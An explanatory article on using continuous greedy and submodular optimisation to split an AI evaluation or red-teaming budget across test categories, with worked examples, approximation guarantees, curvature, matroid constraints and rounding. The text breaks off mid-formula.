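# Continuous greedy and submodular budget allocation for dividing an AI evaluation or red-teaming budget

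## What does it mean to split a testing budget well?

AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems to measure what the systems can do and to learn how they might cause harm. The tests cover many categories, such as cyber misuse, privacy leaks and biased output. Nobody can afford to test every category thoroughly, so someone has to decide how much of the budget each one gets.

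Mathematicians have long studied this kind of decision, mostly for other uses such as placing sensors or buying advertisements. One of their methods, continuous greedy, spends a budget in small slices, putting each where it currently adds the most value. If returns diminish in the required sense, the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Whether that guarantee applies to AI testing depends on what the testers want to achieve, and on whether they commit the whole budget in advance or adjust later spending based on early results.

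### Test suites, red teams and their cost

A test suite is a fixed set of test items from one category, such as a few hundred programming problems or a thousand requests that a safe system should refuse. A program gives the system every item and scores the answers. Researchers usually call a suite a benchmark when they share it to compare systems.

A red team is a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the team's ability to adapt its tests to the system as a key advantage over benchmarks. The team starts from a threat model, which CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes as an account of the system, its relevant weaknesses and the situations in which they might matter. Testers then try to break the system, see how it reacts, and try again. Each distinct failure they expose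 is a finding.

The budget pays for staff hours, calls to the tested system and to the models that grade its answers, and computing time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) put the cost of one large comparison of AI agents (systems that use tools over many steps) at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. That averages under two dollars a run, but costs vary widely. One pass through an airline customer-service benchmark cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the agent. One pass through PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce published machine-learning research, cost about $9,500. Agents also behave differently from run to run, and repeating the whole comparison eight times to get more reliable results would cost roughly $320,000.

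Human red-teaming adds wages to the budget. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups past manual exercises by number of testers, from fewer than 100 to 1,000 or more. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), organisations with fewer resources may not manage this kind of testing at scale. The paper also suggests that better automation could reserve human hours for the areas of highest value, but someone still has to identify those areas.

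### Breadth and depth

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as a form of measurement, compares two ways to spend 50 hours of testing. In the first, 50 testers spend one hour each on a wide range of attacks. In the second, five experts spend ten hours each developing elaborate multi-turn attacks in a single category. Neither plan is better in every respect, because the broad one better represents the whole range of possible attacks, while the deep one produces attacks hard enough to distinguish between systems that resist all the easy ones.

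Whether the broad or the deep plan finds more depends on how quickly failures turn up within a category. Suppose there are 25 categories. The broad plan gives each of them two hours, and the deep plan gives five of them ten hours each and the rest nothing. If two hours turn up most of what ten hours would, the broad plan finds far more. But if the serious failures only appear once a tester has spent a day learning how the system reacts, the broad plan may miss nearly all of them.

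A testing plan that looks broad can also produce narrow coverage. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a way to steer human red teams, warns that testers with open-ended instructions drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. They then produce many near-identical attacks on some weaknesses and miss others. Paying for more attacks is expensive and may not help, since several testers can exploit the same weakness.

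Evaluators with fixed suites face a similar choice between spending the next dollar on a new task and spending it on repeating an old one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats to get the smallest margin of error around a score (the narrowest confidence interval).

### The budget problem in symbols

Suppose there are n categories. An allocation is a list of amounts x₁, …, xₙ, where xᵢ is what category i receives in money, hours or compute. The amounts share one unit and the total budget is B. The problem is then to

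maximise f(x₁, …, xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Most of the difficulty is in defining f, the value of the testing. It could be the expected number of distinct findings, that number weighted by severity, or the precision of a score, and these can require opposite allocations. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, note that an evaluator estimating average accuracy may do best to spread runs thinly over many items, while one looking for consequential failures gains by concentrating them.

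If spending on every category but one is fixed, f gives the remaining category's return curve, which is the value obtained as a function of what the testers spend there. The marginal return is the extra value from the next small unit of that spending.

Advertisers faced this problem first. A firm that divides its budget among television, newspapers and websites has to decide how much to give each source, not just whether to use it, as *Non-monotone DR-Submodular Function Maximization* (2016) explains. In a typical model, which appears in *Provable Non-Convex Optimization and Algorithm Validation via Submodularity* (2019), each unit of spending on a channel has some chance p of influencing a particular customer, so the chance that x units influence that customer is 1 − (1 − p)^x. If we replace the customer with a hidden failure and the channel with a test category, the same formula gives the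 chance that testing exposes the failure. With an illustrative p of 0.2, the first unit adds 0.20 to that chance, the second 0.16 and the third 0.128.

Alon and colleagues had an algorithm with the 1 − 1/e guarantee for advertising budgets by 2012, and Soma and colleagues extended the guarantee to a wider class of problems in 2014, according to *Maximizing Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraints* (2016). The formula assumes that every unit of spending has the same chance of success as the one before, which is plausible for a poster but much less plausible for a red-teamer who learns from each attempt.

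### Three suites and money for two

The main ideas are easier to see when testers either run a whole suite or skip it. In this invented example, three suites cost the same and the budget covers two. The value of a selection is the number of different failure types it reveals.

| Suite | Failure types it reveals | New types if it comes first | New types if R is already in |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
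| Q | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | – |

This value is monotone: another suite can never make the number of revealed types go down. It is also submodular, which means that a suite adds no more to a larger selection than to a smaller one inside it. Suite P adds three types to an empty selection but only one once R is there, because R has already revealed types 1 and 2. In symbols, for any selection S contained in a larger selection T, and any suite e outside T,

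f(S with e) − f(S) ≥ f(T with e) − f(T).

The matching property for amounts is called DR-submodularity, where DR stands for diminishing returns. It holds when the same increase in spending on any category never adds more if spending on that category or any other is already higher.

The obvious procedure is greedy selection. It starts with no suites and adds the one with the largest gain, then recalculates the gains and repeats until the money runs out. Here it picks R first because R reveals four types, the most of any suite. P and Q both overlap with R, so each would now add only one type, and greedy selection ends with five whichever it picks. The best pair is P and Q, which together reveal all six, but greedy selection misses it because it never takes back a pick.

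In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a limit on how much value greedy selection can lose. If the value is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty selection, then greedy selection of K items reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of the best value that any K items can reach. This guaranteed share is called the algorithm's approximation ratio. It is 75% for two picks, about 70% for three and 65% for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as K grows.

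The guarantee follows from how much each pick shrinks the gap between the best value and the current value. Adding all K items of the best selection to the current one would close the gap, since extra items never lower the value. By submodularity, at least one of those items would close at least 1/K of the gap by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well as that item. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/K of the remaining gap. In the example, the gap starts at six types and each pick has to close at least half of what remains. R closes four, the second pick closes one, and one type stays hidden. The theorem guarantees 75% of six, or 4.5 types. Since types come in whole numbers, greedy selection had to find at least five, and it found exactly that minimum.

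Testers accept the possible loss in exchange for speed. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) works with one pool of 114 benchmarks. Picking ten of them greedily takes about 1,100 gain calculations, while there are some 68 trillion different sets of ten. Smola also notes that no efficient algorithm can improve on the 63% guarantee in general.

More computation can improve the guarantee slightly. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a variant that tries every first pick, continues greedily from each, and keeps the best result. With two picks, this amounts to checking every pair, so it finds P and Q. With ten picks, the guarantee rises from 65% to about 69%.

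When suites differ in cost, the natural rule is to add the suite with the largest gain per dollar. But that rule can spend money on a cheap suite that adds little and leave too little for an expensive one that would have added much more. Smola therefore compares the rule's selection with the best single affordable suite and keeps the better of the two. The guarantee for this procedure is only half as large, about 32%.

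### Fixed suites and tests that learn

In the example, the testers knew before spending anything which failure types each suite would reveal. This is an idealisation, but a usable one for fixed suites, because their items stay the same and results from earlier systems give some idea of how much two suites overlap. The testers can then choose a fixed allocation, which is a division of the budget made before seeing any results.

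Red-teamers often start with less information and gain more as they test. In adaptive red-teaming, they need a policy, meaning a rule for choosing or building each test based on the results so far. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, automate this process with one model that writes a test for the target and another that judges the target's response. The judgments so far then guide the choice of the next risk category. On every target with a baseline, this loop found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts. The researchers caution that counts of failures found this way do not estimate how often failures occur in actual use.

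This difference affects any guarantee in two ways. First, one success can raise the value of the next hour in the same category. A tester who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the system's safety restrictions, may quickly find several more that work the same way. Returns then rise, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Second, a guarantee of 63% of what the best fixed allocation achieves doesn't tell us how much better a good policy would have done, since a policy can move money out of a category that is yielding nothing.

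### The nearest published work

No published study appears to apply continuous greedy itself to dividing an AI evaluation or red-teaming budget. The closest in form comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of queries among a pool of attacks, each of which looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it. Every attack starts with zero queries. At each step, the procedure looks at the increases that fit within the remaining total and makes the one that gives the most improvement per added query. Some attacks ended up with only 100 or 200 queries out of a possible 1,000, because further queries rarely improved the result.

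With 12,000 queries in total, the resulting mixtures matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, on at least 10 of 13 classifiers not used in the tuning. This held for each of the three measures of change that allowed a comparison. The result is good evidence that dividing a budget greedily can work in practice and carry over to new systems. The method is still ordinary greedy selection in sizeable steps, and Scionis and colleagues call it a heuristic.

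Other work uses the same mathematics only to choose what to include. Smola selects whole benchmarks, and *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Nian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) selects individual test items for tuning prompts. Both rely on the 1978 theorem. *ProfBench* (2025) does divide a fixed number of runs across tasks, but it does so to make the overall score less noisy, and its problem is small enough to solve directly by dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller versions of the problem.

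When researchers adjust the budget as results come in, they mostly use Thompson sampling. This method keeps a running estimate of how likely each option is to produce a failure, draws a random value from each estimate, and tests the option with the highest draw, so uncertain options still get tested. Zhang and colleagues use it to choose among risk categories, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) includes it among several ways to order a library of known attacks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use it to decide which of 70 airline customer-service scenarios to run again. In a replay of recorded trials, 50 runs chosen this way found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% for an equal split.

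Continuous greedy has been used to allocate budgets in other fields. *Toward Optimal Coupon Allocation in Social Networks* (2018) adapts it to decide who should receive which discounts. The algorithm first finds a fractional answer and then rounds it to whole coupons. That method could start from a mathematical model of how people influence one another, but testing teams have no comparably settled model of how findings grow with spending.

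## How does continuous greedy work, and where does the 63% come from?

Ordinary greedy selection adds a whole suite at a time, which is why it missed the best pair in the three-suite example. Continuous greedy adds a small fraction at a time and recalculates every marginal return before the next addition. Jan Vondrák introduced the algorithm in 2008 for problems of choosing whole items. *Maximizing a Monotone Submodular Function Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Calinescu, Chekuri and colleagues, 2011) used it to reach 1 − 1/e under a broad class of limits on which items can be combined. *Guaranteed Non-convex Optimization* (Bian, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues, 2016) extended it from choosing whole items to choosing amounts, as dividing a testing budget requires.

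### What is half a suite worth?

To work in fractions, the algorithm needs a value for half a suite, even though testers either run a suite or skip it. The usual solution is to treat the fraction as a probability. Each suite i gets a number yᵢ between 0 and 1, and a random selection R includes each suite independently with that probability. The value of the list y is the expected value of the selection:

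F(y) = E[f(R)] = Σ f(S) · ∏ yᵢ · ∏ (1 − yⱼ),

where the sum runs over all selections S, the first product over the suites in S and the second over the suites outside it. F is called the multilinear extension of f.

In the three-suite example, let p, q and r be the probabilities of running P, Q and R. Failure types 1 and 2 stay hidden only if the draw leaves out both P and R, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). Types 4 and 5 depend on Q and R in the same way, while only P reveals type 3 and only Q reveals type 6. Adding these up gives

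F(p, q, r) = 2[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)] + 2[1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)] + p + q.

The marginal returns are the derivatives of this formula: 3 − 2r for P, 3 − 2r for Q, and 4 − 2p − 2q for R. None of them rises when any of the three probabilities rises. This is the DR-submodularity of the previous section, which for a smooth function means that every second derivative is zero or negative:

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≤ 0 for all i and j, including i = j.

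The condition covers a category's own returns when i = j and the effect of one category on another when i ≠ j. The multilinear extension of a submodular function always satisfies the condition, because its second derivatives are zero when i = j and never positive otherwise.

When the budget is money, hours or compute, the value f(x₁, …, xₙ) is already defined for any amounts, so the algorithm can work on f directly, without this device.

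### The algorithm

Suppose f is monotone and DR-submodular, and the budget and any other limits determine which allocations are feasible. The user chooses the number of steps, K.

1. Start with nothing allocated: x = 0.
2. Compute the marginal return ∂f/∂xᵢ of every category at the current x.
3. Among all feasible allocations, find the one with the highest score Σ vᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and call it v.
4. Add v/K to x, and go back to step 2 until K steps are complete.

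In effect, v is a plan for spending the entire budget as if the current marginal returns would last. Because they won't, the algorithm carries out only 1/K of the plan before making a new one. The final allocation is the average of K feasible plans, so it is also feasible as long as any mixture of two feasible allocations is feasible, which is true of a budget.

Step 3 is easy when the total budget is the only limit. If a unit of category i costs cᵢ, a dollar spent there adds (∂f/∂xᵢ)/cᵢ to the score. The best plan spends all of B on the category where this ratio is highest, and carrying out 1/K of that plan means spending B/K there. The algorithm therefore spends each slice of B/K on the category with the highest marginal return per dollar.

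Here is an invented example. Category A hides 12 failures and category B hides 6, and each day of testing in a category has a 20% chance of exposing any given failure there. The expected number of findings is

f = 12(1 − 0.8^a) + 6(1 − 0.8^b),

where a and b are the days spent on each. The team has ten days and uses ten slices of one day. At the start, A's marginal return is 2.68 findings per day and B's is 1.34. A gets the first four days, by which time its marginal return has dropped to 1.10. B gets the fifth day, and from then on the two categories alternate. The result is seven days for A and three for B, with 12.41 expected findings. An equal split would give 12.10, and the best possible division (about 6.55 and 3.45 days) gives 12.44.

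In the three-suite example, each suite's probability also can't exceed 1. The plan v therefore can't put the money for two suites into R alone, so it consists of two whole suites. With K = 2, the run goes as follows.

| | P | Q | R | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal returns at the start | 3 | 3 | 4 | |
| After adding half of the plan "P and R" | ½ | 0 | ½ | 3 |
| New marginal returns | 2 | 2 | 3 | |
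| After adding half of the plan "Q and R" | ½ | ½ | 1 | 5 |

P and Q tie at both steps, and in the table the algorithm picks P first and then Q. It ends at (½, ½, 1) with a value of 5, compared with 6 for the best pair. More steps would not help, because R's marginal return is always one higher than P's or Q's. Every plan therefore includes R, and the final value is 5 however ties are broken. Ordinary greedy selection also reached 5, so taking small steps doesn't correct every greedy mistake.

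Bian and colleagues call their version a variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for a different class of problems. The original method moves from x towards v, which shrinks the earlier choices to make room for the new one. Continuous greedy adds the new choice without shrinking the earlier ones, because of how its proof works.

### Why the gap closes fast enough

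A DR-submodular function need not be concave, so its value at a mixture of two allocations can fall below the average of their values. In the three-suite example, P alone is worth 3 and R alone is worth 4, but half of each is worth only 3, less than the average of 3.5. Moving money between overlapping suites can therefore lower the total value before raising it, and a method that makes small improvements may get stuck at the worse allocation.

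However, the function is concave whenever spending only goes up. Suppose the testers start at x and add more and more of a plan v whose amounts are all zero or positive. After a share s of the plan, the value is f(x + sv), and its second derivative in s is

Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Every product vᵢvⱼ is zero or positive and every second derivative is zero or negative, so the sum can't be positive. The rate of gain therefore never rises along a straight line in direction v, which is why continuous greedy only adds.

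Now let x* be the best feasible allocation and x the current one. Let v* be the top-up that raises every category to at least its level in x*. It adds x*ᵢ − xᵢ where that is positive and nothing elsewhere. The proof then takes four lines:

1. f(x + v*) ≥ f(x*), because x + v* spends at least as much as x* on every category and f is monotone.
2. The rate of gain from v* at x is at least f(x + v*) − f(x), because f is concave in that direction.
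3. The rate of gain from the chosen plan v is at least the rate from v*. The top-up never exceeds x*, so it is feasible, and the algorithm picked the feasible plan with the highest rate.
4. Therefore the rate of gain from v is at least f(x*) − f(x).

The last line is the key step. It shows that the available rate of gain is always at least as large as the remaining gap to the optimum. The allocation x + v* may exceed the budget, but it is never funded. The argument only requires that returns still diminish at that level of spending.

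If the slices are very thin, each one closes at least a fraction 1/K of the remaining gap, as each pick does in ordinary greedy selection. After K slices, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap is left, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as K grows. If f is zero when nothing is spent, the original gap equals the optimal value, so the algorithm achieves at least about 63% of the optimum.

The argument also suggests why the algorithm often does better than 63%. The proof uses only the fact that the rate of gain is at least as large as the gap. In the ten-day example, the initial gap is 12.44 findings, while the rate of gain from spending all ten days on A is 26.8.

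### What errors cost

Each slice actually brings in a little less than its marginal return promises, because returns fall while the testers are spending it. The first day on A promises 2.68 findings but yields 2.40. The bound that Bian and colleagues prove accounts for this, and for mistakes in choosing the plan. If f(0) = 0,

f(x_K) ≥ (1 − e^(−α)) · f(x*) − L/(2K) − Lδ/2,

where x_K is the allocation after K slices.

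L limits how quickly the rate of gain can change as the testers carry out any full plan. In the ten-day example, L is about 60, so with ten slices the error term L/(2K) is about 3. The bound then guarantees only 4.9 findings, while the algorithm achieved 12.41. With 100 slices, the guarantee rises to 7.6. If the team is working out a fixed allocation in advance, thinner slices only add computing time, so the team can make the error term as small as it likes.

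The other two numbers describe how good the chosen plan is at each step. A plan may score only a share α of the highest possible score, and it may fall short by a further fixed amount of δL/2. The loss from δ remains however many slices the team uses. A lower α weakens the ratio itself, because each slice then closes only α/K of the gap:

| α | Guaranteed share of the optimum, ignoring the other errors |
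|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 39% |

With a single budget limit, finding the best plan is trivial if the marginal returns are known. Testers can only estimate those returns, so α mainly measures the effect of bad estimates. If bad estimates sometimes send a slice to a category with half the marginal return of the best one, but never less than half, then α is ½ and the testers keep a guarantee of 39%.

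If there is no formula for the marginal returns, an algorithm can estimate them by evaluating f at nearby allocations. Zhang (2021), in *Scalable Projection-Free Optimization*, gives a version called Black-Box Continuous Greedy that does this and still comes within any chosen error ε of the 63% guarantee. With n categories, the number of evaluations it needs grows as n/ε³ if they are exact and as n³/ε⁵ if they are noisy. Doubling the number of categories therefore doubles the number of evaluations in the exact case and multiplies it by eight in the noisy one. This is practical if f is a formula or a simulation, but not if each evaluation requires running a testing programme, because the evaluations would use up the budget many times over before the team had chosen an allocation.

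Bian and colleagues tested their algorithm on an advertising problem with the same structure, using Yahoo data on 1,000 search keywords and 10,475 customers. After 50 steps, it achieved more influence than the methods they compared it with. One of these, projected gradient ascent, takes a step uphill and then moves back to the nearest feasible allocation. Its results depended heavily on the step size, which they had to tune by hand.

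### Why no general method does better

Bian and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every monotone DR-submodular function and every set of limits of this kind, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms would exist for many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

*Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2014) summarises two older results that show why 1 − 1/e is hard to beat. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that an algorithm that can only look up the value of one selection at a time would need an exponential number of lookups to beat it. Uriel Feige proved that beating it is NP-hard even when the algorithm has a complete list of what each item covers, like the table of failure types in the three-suite example.

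*Submodularity and Curvature* (Vondrák, 2010) contains a construction that gives some intuition for the 63%. In a simplified version about testing, a large pool of test items consists of ten families of equal size, but the testers can't tell which item belongs to which family. Items within a family don't overlap, and together they reveal every failure. Items from different families overlap as if by chance. The budget covers as many items as there are in one family, so the best choice is to buy a whole family. But almost any selection the testers try will contain a similar number of items from each family. A perfectly even mixture reveals 1 − (1 − 1/10)^10, or about 65%, of the failures, and with more families the figure falls towards 63%. Vondrák adjusts the value function slightly so that all nearly even mixtures have exactly the value they would have if there were no families. The testers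 then learn nothing from trying these mixtures, and they would need an exponential number of attempts to find an uneven one.

Real test suites have labels, and the people who wrote them usually know roughly what they cover. The hardness results also concern problems of growing size, but 12 suites allow only 4,096 possible selections, so a computer can check them all.

### Better guarantees when there is less overlap

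The 63% guarantee holds even if some items become worthless once others are selected, and it improves when this can't happen. Curvature, written c, is the largest share of its standalone value that any item can lose when other items are selected. If c = 0, items don't overlap and their values add up. If c = 1, at least one item can become redundant.

Vondrák shows that continuous greedy guarantees (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimum when the function has curvature c. This is 79% for c = ½ and approaches 100% as c approaches zero. The improvement over 63% comes from counting the value that the current selection would add to the best one, which the first line of the proof above ignores. The current selection would add at least 1 − c of its own value, so the rate of gain is at least f(x*) − c · f(x) instead of f(x*) − f(x).

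Vondrák also proves that this ratio is the best possible, but under a weaker definition of curvature, which only measures how much value items keep when added to the optimal selection. Testers usually can't calculate it because they don't know the optimal selection. Total curvature considers all selections and is easy to calculate by comparing each item's value alone with what it adds when everything else is already included. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward, 2014) proves that a modified continuous greedy guarantees 1 − c/e of the optimal value, up to a small error, where c is the total curvature, and that no efficient method can do better. For c = ½, the guarantee is 82%.

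The method splits the value of a selection into two parts: the sum of what each item would add if it were added last, and the rest. The modified algorithm only accepts plans that do well enough on each part separately. The result matches the optimum on the first part and reaches 63% of the optimum on the second. Since the first part makes up at least 1 − c of the optimum's value, the total is at least 1 − c/e of the optimum.

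Curvature doesn't improve the guarantee much in the examples here. Suite R reveals nothing new once P and Q have run, so c = 1 and the guarantee stays at 63%. In the ten-day example, we can treat each day of testing as a separate item, with up to ten days in each category. A tenth day in one category adds 13% as much as the first, so c is 0.87 and Vondrák's formula gives 67%. Steeply falling returns within a category weaken this guarantee just as much as overlap between categories does.

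### Why ordinary greedy was not enough

When the only limit is the number of equal-cost items, ordinary greedy selection already guarantees 1 − 1/e. Vondrák and his colleagues needed a new algorithm for more complicated limits, called matroid constraints. A matroid is a rule about which selections are allowed, with two properties:

- Removing items from an allowed selection always leaves an allowed selection.
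- If one allowed selection has more items than another, the smaller one can take at least one further item from the larger and still be allowed.

A common case is a partition matroid, which sorts the items into groups and allows at most one from each. This limit applies when each team has time for only one suite, or when testers want at most one suite from each family of similar suites.

Under matroid constraints, ordinary greedy selection guarantees only half of the optimum. *Online Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint with Application to Learning Assignments* (Golovin, Krause and Streeter, 2014) shows this with two advertisements competing for two positions on a page. A similar, invented example has two testing teams that can each run one suite.

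| Option | Failure types it reveals |
|---|---|
| Team 1 runs the general suite | 11 |
| Team 1 runs the cyber suite | 10, all different from those in the general suite |
| Team 2 runs the general suite | 10 of the 11 that Team 1 would find with it |

Team 2 lacks the expertise to run the cyber suite. Greedy selection starts with the largest number and assigns the general suite to Team 1. Team 2 can then add nothing, so the total is 11. The best plan is to give Team 1 the cyber suite and Team 2 the general one, which reveals 20. If we replace 11 and 10 with 101 and 100, greedy selection gets 101 out of 200, barely more than half.

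Continuous greedy also begins by assigning the general suite to both teams, but in small increments. As Team 2's share of the general suite grows, the value of having Team 1 run it too declines. Once Team 2's share passes 0.1, the cyber suite is the better option for Team 1 for the rest of the run. The run ends with Team 2 fully assigned to the general suite and Team 1 split between 0.1 of the general suite and 0.9 of the cyber suite. The expected value is 19.1 out of 20.

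*Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák, 2007) raised the guarantee from ½ to 1 − 1/e for a special class of functions that includes coverage problems like the one above. Continuous greedy then extended the 1 − 1/e guarantee to all monotone submodular functions.

The slices don't have to be extremely thin. In Golovin and colleagues' TabularGreedy method, the positions take turns adding one slice each. With a single slice, this is a simple greedy method that fills one position after another. For two teams, its guarantee is 55% with ten slices and 62% with a hundred.

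### Turning fractions into whole suites

Team 1 can't run nine tenths of one suite and one tenth of another, so a step called rounding turns the fractions into a definite plan. The simplest way to round is to include each suite independently with its assigned probability, but this can break the limits. In the three-suite example, rounding (½, ½, 1) this way would have a one-in-four chance of selecting all three suites, although there is only money for two.

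Pipage rounding avoids this problem by changing two fractions at once, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. The multilinear extension F is convex along such a move. Its second derivative in each fraction is zero, and the cross derivative, which is zero or negative, counts with the opposite sign because the two fractions move in opposite directions. F is therefore at least as high at one end of the move as at the starting point. The procedure goes to that end, where a fraction has reached 0 or 1 or a limit prevents any further change, and then continues with another pair. No step lowers F, so the final selection keeps the 63% guarantee.

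Moving Team 1 entirely to the cyber suite raises the value from 19.1 to 20, while moving it entirely to the general suite lowers the value to 11, so pipage rounding reaches the best plan. In the three-suite example, shifting between P and Q in either direction leaves the value at 5, so the result is R and either P or Q, as with ordinary greedy selection.

According to Sviridenko and colleagues, pipage rounding took most of the original algorithm's running time. Later researchers replaced it with swap rounding. Filmus and Ward avoid fractions entirely. They start with a greedy selection and keep exchanging one item for another, judging each exchange by a modified score that is higher for selections that would still be good if some items dropped out. This method also guarantees 1 − 1/e under any matroid constraint.

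None of this is necessary if spending is divisible. A team can directly carry out an allocation of 6.5 hours to one category and 3.5 to another, and the bound of Bian and colleagues applies to it directly. With a single budget limit, a team can also set the slice B/K to the smallest unit it can schedule, such as a day. Every category then receives a whole number of units, as in the ten-day example, although thicker slices make the L/(2K) error larger. If some categories must receive a minimum amount, the algorithm can start from those minimums instead of zero.

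Test runs come in whole numbers too, but this rarely matters when there are many of them. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar problem in the design of experiments, where a researcher decides how often to repeat each of several measurements. It treats the numbers of repetitions as continuous, assuming the total is large enough for rounding to introduce very little error. If a team divides 1,000 runs among 12 categories and rounds every amount down, it leaves fewer than 12 runs unassigned. Rounding matters much more when the budget pays for a handful of expensive suites, or for specialists the team can only hire for a whole project.

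## What does a fraction of a budget buy, and when is an exact answer available?

Continuous greedy produces fractions, such as half a suite or 6.5 hours for one category. The kind of testing determines what a fraction buys and how hard it is to find the best division of the budget. When fixed suites overlap, no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum. But when testing is open-ended and every hour has the same chance of success, standard software can find the best division exactly.

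### Three readings of a fraction

A fraction can be the probability of running a whole suite, as in the multilinear extension in the previous section. This suits purchases that a team can't divide, such as a licence for a private benchmark or a contract with a specialist firm. The team then has to round a probability such as ½ up to 1 or down to 0.

A fraction can also be the share of a suite's items that the team runs. With half the money for a suite of 1,000 requests, the team can run 500 of them, chosen at random, and no rounding is needed. If each item is sampled independently with a given probability, the expected value is again a multilinear extension, but over single items instead of whole suites.

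When several items in a suite reveal the same failure, sampling items is more likely to expose it than sampling whole suites. If three items reveal it, running the whole suite with probability ½ exposes the failure half the time. Running each item independently with probability ½ exposes it 87.5% of the time, because the draw has to miss all three for the failure to stay hidden. Sampling items therefore has diminishing returns within a single suite, while the expected value of a suite on its own rises linearly with the probability of running it.

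Finally, a fraction can be an amount of open-ended effort, such as hours of red-teaming or calls to a program that writes new attacks. There is no complete list to work through, so the team can always spend more. The simplest model treats each unit of effort as an independent try with a constant chance of success. This model fits a program that draws attacks at random from an unchanging source, or repeated runs of one task by an agent whose behaviour varies. It fits less well for a red-teamer who learns from earlier tries.

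The multilinear extension doesn't cover open-ended effort, because it isn't defined for amounts above 1. In *Maximizing Monotone Submodular Functions over the Integer Lattice*, Soma and Yoshida (2015) had to construct a new extension for larger amounts to adapt continuous greedy to purchases of several units of the same item. They also needed a way to round its fractions without breaking the limits.

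### The same failure in two suites

An invented example shows how much the interpretation matters. A team has two suites of 100 items, each with exactly one item that reveals a certain failure, and a budget that covers 100 items. Alternatively, the team spends that budget on 100 independent tries across two open-ended categories, where each try has a 1% chance of exposing the failure.

| What a fraction means | Chance if one option gets everything | Chance if each gets half |
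|---|---|---|
| Probability of running a whole suite | 100% | 75% |
| Share of a suite's items | 100% | 75% |
| Number of independent tries | 63% | 63% |

With fixed suites, half of each suite has a 50% chance of containing the revealing item. In a quarter of cases both halves contain it, so the team finds the same failure twice, and in another quarter neither does. Finishing one suite avoids this waste because the team never runs the same item twice. With independent tries, an hour is just as likely to duplicate earlier work in its own category as in the other one, so only the total number of tries matters. (The 63% in the table is close to 1 − 1/e because the same kind of formula produces it, but here it is the chance of finding a failure, not an approximation ratio.)

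If the team runs a share a of one suite and 1 − a of the other, its chance of finding the failure is 1 − a(1 − a), which is lowest at the even split. Both suites have the same marginal return there, so a method that only compares marginal returns would not move away from that split.

Sampling items from a large suite is much like making open-ended, independent tries when many items reveal the failure and the team runs only a small share of the suite. If ten items reveal the failure and the team samples 10% of the suite, the chance of missing all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. A model of independent tries with the same average number of successes gives 37%.

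### Why independent tries make the problem easier

Let pᵢₜ be the chance that one unit of effort in category i exposes failure t. After xᵢ units in every category, the chance that the team has found the failure is

1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢₜ)^(xᵢ).

To simplify this, let λᵢₜ = −ln(1 − pᵢₜ), which is the rate at which category i exposes failure t. A 20% chance per unit corresponds to a rate of 0.223. The formula becomes

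1 − exp(−Σ λᵢₜxᵢ),

where the sum runs over the categories. The amounts now enter only through a weighted sum, which is linear. The function 1 − e^(−s) is concave, and a concave function of a linear one is also concave. To check this directly, suppose the team changes its allocation in any direction d, where dᵢ is positive for categories that gain money and negative for those that lose it. The second derivative along that direction is

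−(Σ λᵢₜdᵢ)² · exp(−Σ λᵢₜxᵢ),

which is never positive, whatever the signs in d. DR-submodularity alone guarantees this only when no category loses money, or when none gains any. Here it also holds when the team moves money from one category to another, which is where fixed suites cause trouble.

The total value of the testing is the sum of these chances over all failures, perhaps weighted by severity, and a sum of concave functions is concave. An allocation that no small change can improve is therefore the best one overall, and standard convex optimisation methods will find it. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Robust Budget Allocation via Continuous Submodular Functions*, make the same point about advertising, where the formula is identical. Bian and colleagues also use this formula as an example of a DR-submodular function. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%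 across the whole class of such functions, but this one is easier to maximise.

Concavity also gives the team a way to check any proposed allocation x. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the optimum can't exceed

f(x) + max Σ (vᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

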